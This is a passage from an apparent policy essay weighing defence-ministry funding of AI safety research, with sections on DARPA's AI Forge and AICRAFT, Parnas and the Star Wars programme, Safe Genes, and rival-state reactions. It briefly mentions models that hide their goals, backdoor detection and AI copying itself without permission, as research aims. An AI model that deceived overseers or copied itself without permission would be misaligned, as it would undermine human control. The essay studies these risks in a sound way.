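The funding would do more harm than good only if the added danger from military use outweighed the benefits to everyone else. Hospitals and banks use the same models as armies, and a lower risk of losing control of AI would protect people everywhere. The harm might outweigh the benefits if a project made AI agents better at obeying orders in battle and had few other uses, but a published method for detecting deceptive models seems very unlikely to do more harm than good.

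If DARPA cancelled AI Forge, the $40 million would probably stay in the defence budget, and might well pay for military AI with no safety research attached. Someone who wants less military AI should therefore usually prefer the civilian research. The main exception would be if the research made voters or researchers more comfortable with a much larger military AI programme.

### The dispute over AICRAFT

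In spring 2026 AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, its DARPA-funded pilot for testing alignment ideas, on an AI safety forum. A commenter strongly opposed to war compared this to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for "environmentally friendly" oil extraction. The commenter thought that armed forces were among the organisations most likely to misuse AI, and that they wanted alignment only so they could build AI that was as dangerous as possible. The commenter also accused the United States of breaking international law in Iran and Venezuela, and wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace.

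AE Studio replied that AICRAFT was basic research, so the objection would rule out all basic research on alignment. It argued that the military would build AI anyway, and that the military's systems would be worse aligned if alignment researchers refused to help. It thought the commenter cared more about avoiding complicity than about preventing a catastrophe.

The comparison with oil is misleading in one respect, because only oil companies need better ways to extract oil, whereas a hospital could use a better way to detect a deceptive model. A fairer comparison would be an oil company funding published research on leaking pipes. Water companies could use the results too, although the research would also make new oil pipelines easier to approve.

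The commenter's argument about moral principles is better. A model that follows instructions perfectly will do terrible things if its operator asks for them. AE Studio dismissed the idea of giving AI moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal, but AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests. The defence department takes such limits seriously enough that Hegseth, in his memo, told it to use models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. Researchers who make models more obedient are therefore helping the department's side of this disagreement, even if their grant is for basic research.

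AE Studio's replies are also hard to reconcile. If AICRAFT is pure science with no military application, refusing to take part will hardly affect the military's systems. If refusing would make those systems noticeably worse, the work is useful to the military, and the commenter has good reason to ask what the systems are for. AE Studio had itself argued in its advertisement that armed forces can't field AI that hides its goals or behaves unpredictably, so their needs will drive alignment research. But the critics' argument starts from the same claim, and the Pentagon's haste again counts against that claim.

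AE Studio is right that the military will build AI whatever these researchers do. But a researcher with other funding could publish the same result without joining AICRAFT, and the Pentagon could still use it. AE Studio's argument is stronger for the risky ideas AICRAFT was looking for, which might otherwise go untested. AE Studio receives the DARPA money, which is a reason to look for independent evidence of what the Pentagon wants.

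### Taking money from a ministry one opposes

AE Studio mainly considered whether the work would do good overall, while the commenter also considered whether people who oppose what a ministry does should work for it.

Suppose a team invents a way to detect when a model is hiding its goals, and publishes the method and the code. If the team, the experiments and the publication date are the same, armies learn exactly as much whether a science ministry or a defence ministry funds the work. A researcher who would accept only the science ministry's money therefore cannot be objecting to the effects of the discovery.

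The researcher may instead worry about complicity, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrongdoing by helping or supporting them. By accepting a grant, the team may improve the ministry's reputation or become reluctant to criticise it. The worry is stronger if the ministry gets something others don't, such as early access to the results or a chance to recruit the team's students. If the ministry only funds the work, the worry is weaker, and the team can reply that money spent on its experiments can't buy weapons.

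A researcher can therefore consistently believe that a programme does good and still refuse to join it. A minister need not share these scruples but should take them into account, because the programme will achieve less if some of the best people stay away. Giving the money to a civilian institute would probably attract some of them, but not those who object to taking defence money at all.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

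In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", needed software to track incoming missiles and direct weapons against them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for the US Navy for years, joined a panel that advised on the computing. The panel's ten members earned $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas resigned in June 1985.

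Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, had no general objection to defence research, but argued on technical grounds that nobody could trust the software for a missile shield, partly because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Some people told Parnas that they agreed but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. Parnas asked whether this was honest, since the public was paying for a missile shield. Parnas claimed no expertise in ethics, but concluded that nothing justified keeping up the pretence to get research money.

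Parnas also thought the defence department judged research poorly, because many of its officials did not understand the software they were buying and expensive reports went unread. If the project contained good research, Parnas wanted teams of scientists and engineers to manage it as part of a broader programme. This judgement rests on personal experience from decades ago, and Parnas allowed for some exceptions. But the remedy is similar to letting the National Science Foundation's reviewers choose AI safety projects.

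The point about honesty counts against researchers who promise a ministry a military advantage they don't expect to deliver, but not against a ministry that openly pays for civilian safety research. Some scientists faced the same temptation in the 1980s. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's missile shield wasn't real but said it was good for their laboratories.

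By then Parnas wanted no more contracts from the American military, which seemed likely to misuse even reasonable weapons, but would consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada safer. The payer made no difference to the effects in the thought experiment, but it matters who the customer is in a military contract, because the customer usually controls the results. When researchers publish, every army gets the results, so this reason for preferring one payer to another mostly disappears.

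Some academics went further and asked their colleagues to boycott the project. *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, published in The Scientist, argued that academics should not press one another to choose research for political reasons. Another article in The Scientist accepted that organised resistance could damage universities, but argued that an uncontrolled nuclear arms race would be far worse. An alignment researcher who turns down defence money has to settle that argument only if they also want others to turn it down.

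### Safe Genes

DARPA has funded safety research on a mainly civilian technology before. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a mistake could also spread. According to DARPA (2019), researchers had no adequate way to limit a gene drive's spread predictably when the agency launched its Safe Genes programme in 2017.

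DARPA's *Safe Genes* programme paid outside teams to find ways to control, counter and reverse genetic changes. Its stated purpose was to protect members of the armed forces from accidental or deliberate misuse of gene editing. Renee Wegrzyn, who managed the programme, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok* that a country prepared for accidents would be 80% of the way to dealing with an attack. Supporters of defence funding similarly argue that a safeguard against an AI model's own errors may also help against an enemy.

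DARPA promised to consider ethics from the start, but people still suspected its motives. In December 2017 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, publicised emails it had obtained through open-records requests and claimed that DARPA was spending $100 million on gene drives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *DARPA invests $100 million in gene-altering technology* (2017) repeated that figure, but Gizmodo reported that DARPA told reporters the correct one was $65 million. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group said in Friends of the Earth's *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives* that the funding raised "alarming questions about this entire field". AlterNet (2017) reported that Thomas also thought the funding might break a treaty against the hostile use of environmental modification, and that it strengthened the case for banning gene drives.

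Scientists disagreed about the danger of gene drives. Andrea Crisanti, one of the technology's developers, told Verdict that it would work too slowly on mosquitoes to have a military use. The geneticist Neil Gemmell thought that it could obviously do harm, and that defence agencies were therefore right to study how to stop it. Safe Genes had made DARPA the world's largest government funder of gene-drive research. Scientific American's *U.S. Defense Agencies Grapple with Gene Drives* reports that the policy researcher Todd Kuiken welcomed the extra money but was uneasy about the military's interest.

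The emails were about money and influence, and were not evidence of a weapon. But Kuiken had reason to be uneasy, because when a military agency dominates a field, suspicion of the agency affects everyone in it. AI safety is currently less exposed because private donors provide most of its money. A ministry could also avoid some suspicion by publishing its budgets and grant agreements before campaigners ask for them.

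Some tools are also easier to misuse than others. Another DARPA programme, Insect Allies, studied how insects could carry genetically modified viruses to crops. Olena's *Questions Raised About DARPA-Funded Crop Program* reports that critics writing in *Science* feared someone could turn this into a weapon. A method for stopping a gene drive would be much harder to use to attack anyone. In AI, a tool that detects backdoors is fairly hard to misuse, while a method that makes agents carry out any order would help whoever gives the orders.

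### How rival states might react

Other governments may not believe that a defence ministry is funding research that benefits everyone. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) warns that close ties between AI companies and armed forces could increase distrust between countries and push them to separate their technology industries. Companies and governments that depend on each other may also feel pressure to remove safeguards and deploy AI too soon. Bego notes that American officials already treat almost all Chinese technology as potentially military, because the Chinese state can call on any company to help its army. Other countries could come to see American companies in the same way.

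Bego writes about defence investment in AI generally, not safety research, and calls the paper's conclusions speculative. But the worry could easily extend to universities. The American list of foreign institutions covers the whole of Fudan University, and Chinese officials could likewise treat every university in AI Forge as part of the American military.

A rival that thinks it is losing may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people competed to develop AI, choosing between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them less careful. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment, but if China believed that safety research was giving America much better weapons, it might test its own weapons less. Publication reduces this danger because China would get the same results. The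 administration's plans for AI infrastructure are also much more likely to alarm a rival than AI Forge is.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons. Some AI safety methods, such as a way to stop a system copying itself without permission, might meet the same conditions. Others would be harder to share because they also make a model more capable or easier to deploy.

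American policy on sharing is mixed. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but Trump said that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AI Forge's open-source rule allows more sharing than that remark suggests, and officials could weaken or drop the rule if they decide to follow Trump's position.

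In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this meant neither country would launch a major military operation unless a human was involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

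Safety research could help here, because neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping its promise. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies verification methods and shared protocols as especially suitable for joint work. If a defence ministry funded published research on verification, a rival would have less to fear from it than from research on obedient agents, and could use the results to check the ministry's conduct. Verification is technically difficult, since a record that an officer approved a strike does not show whether the officer had time to think about it.
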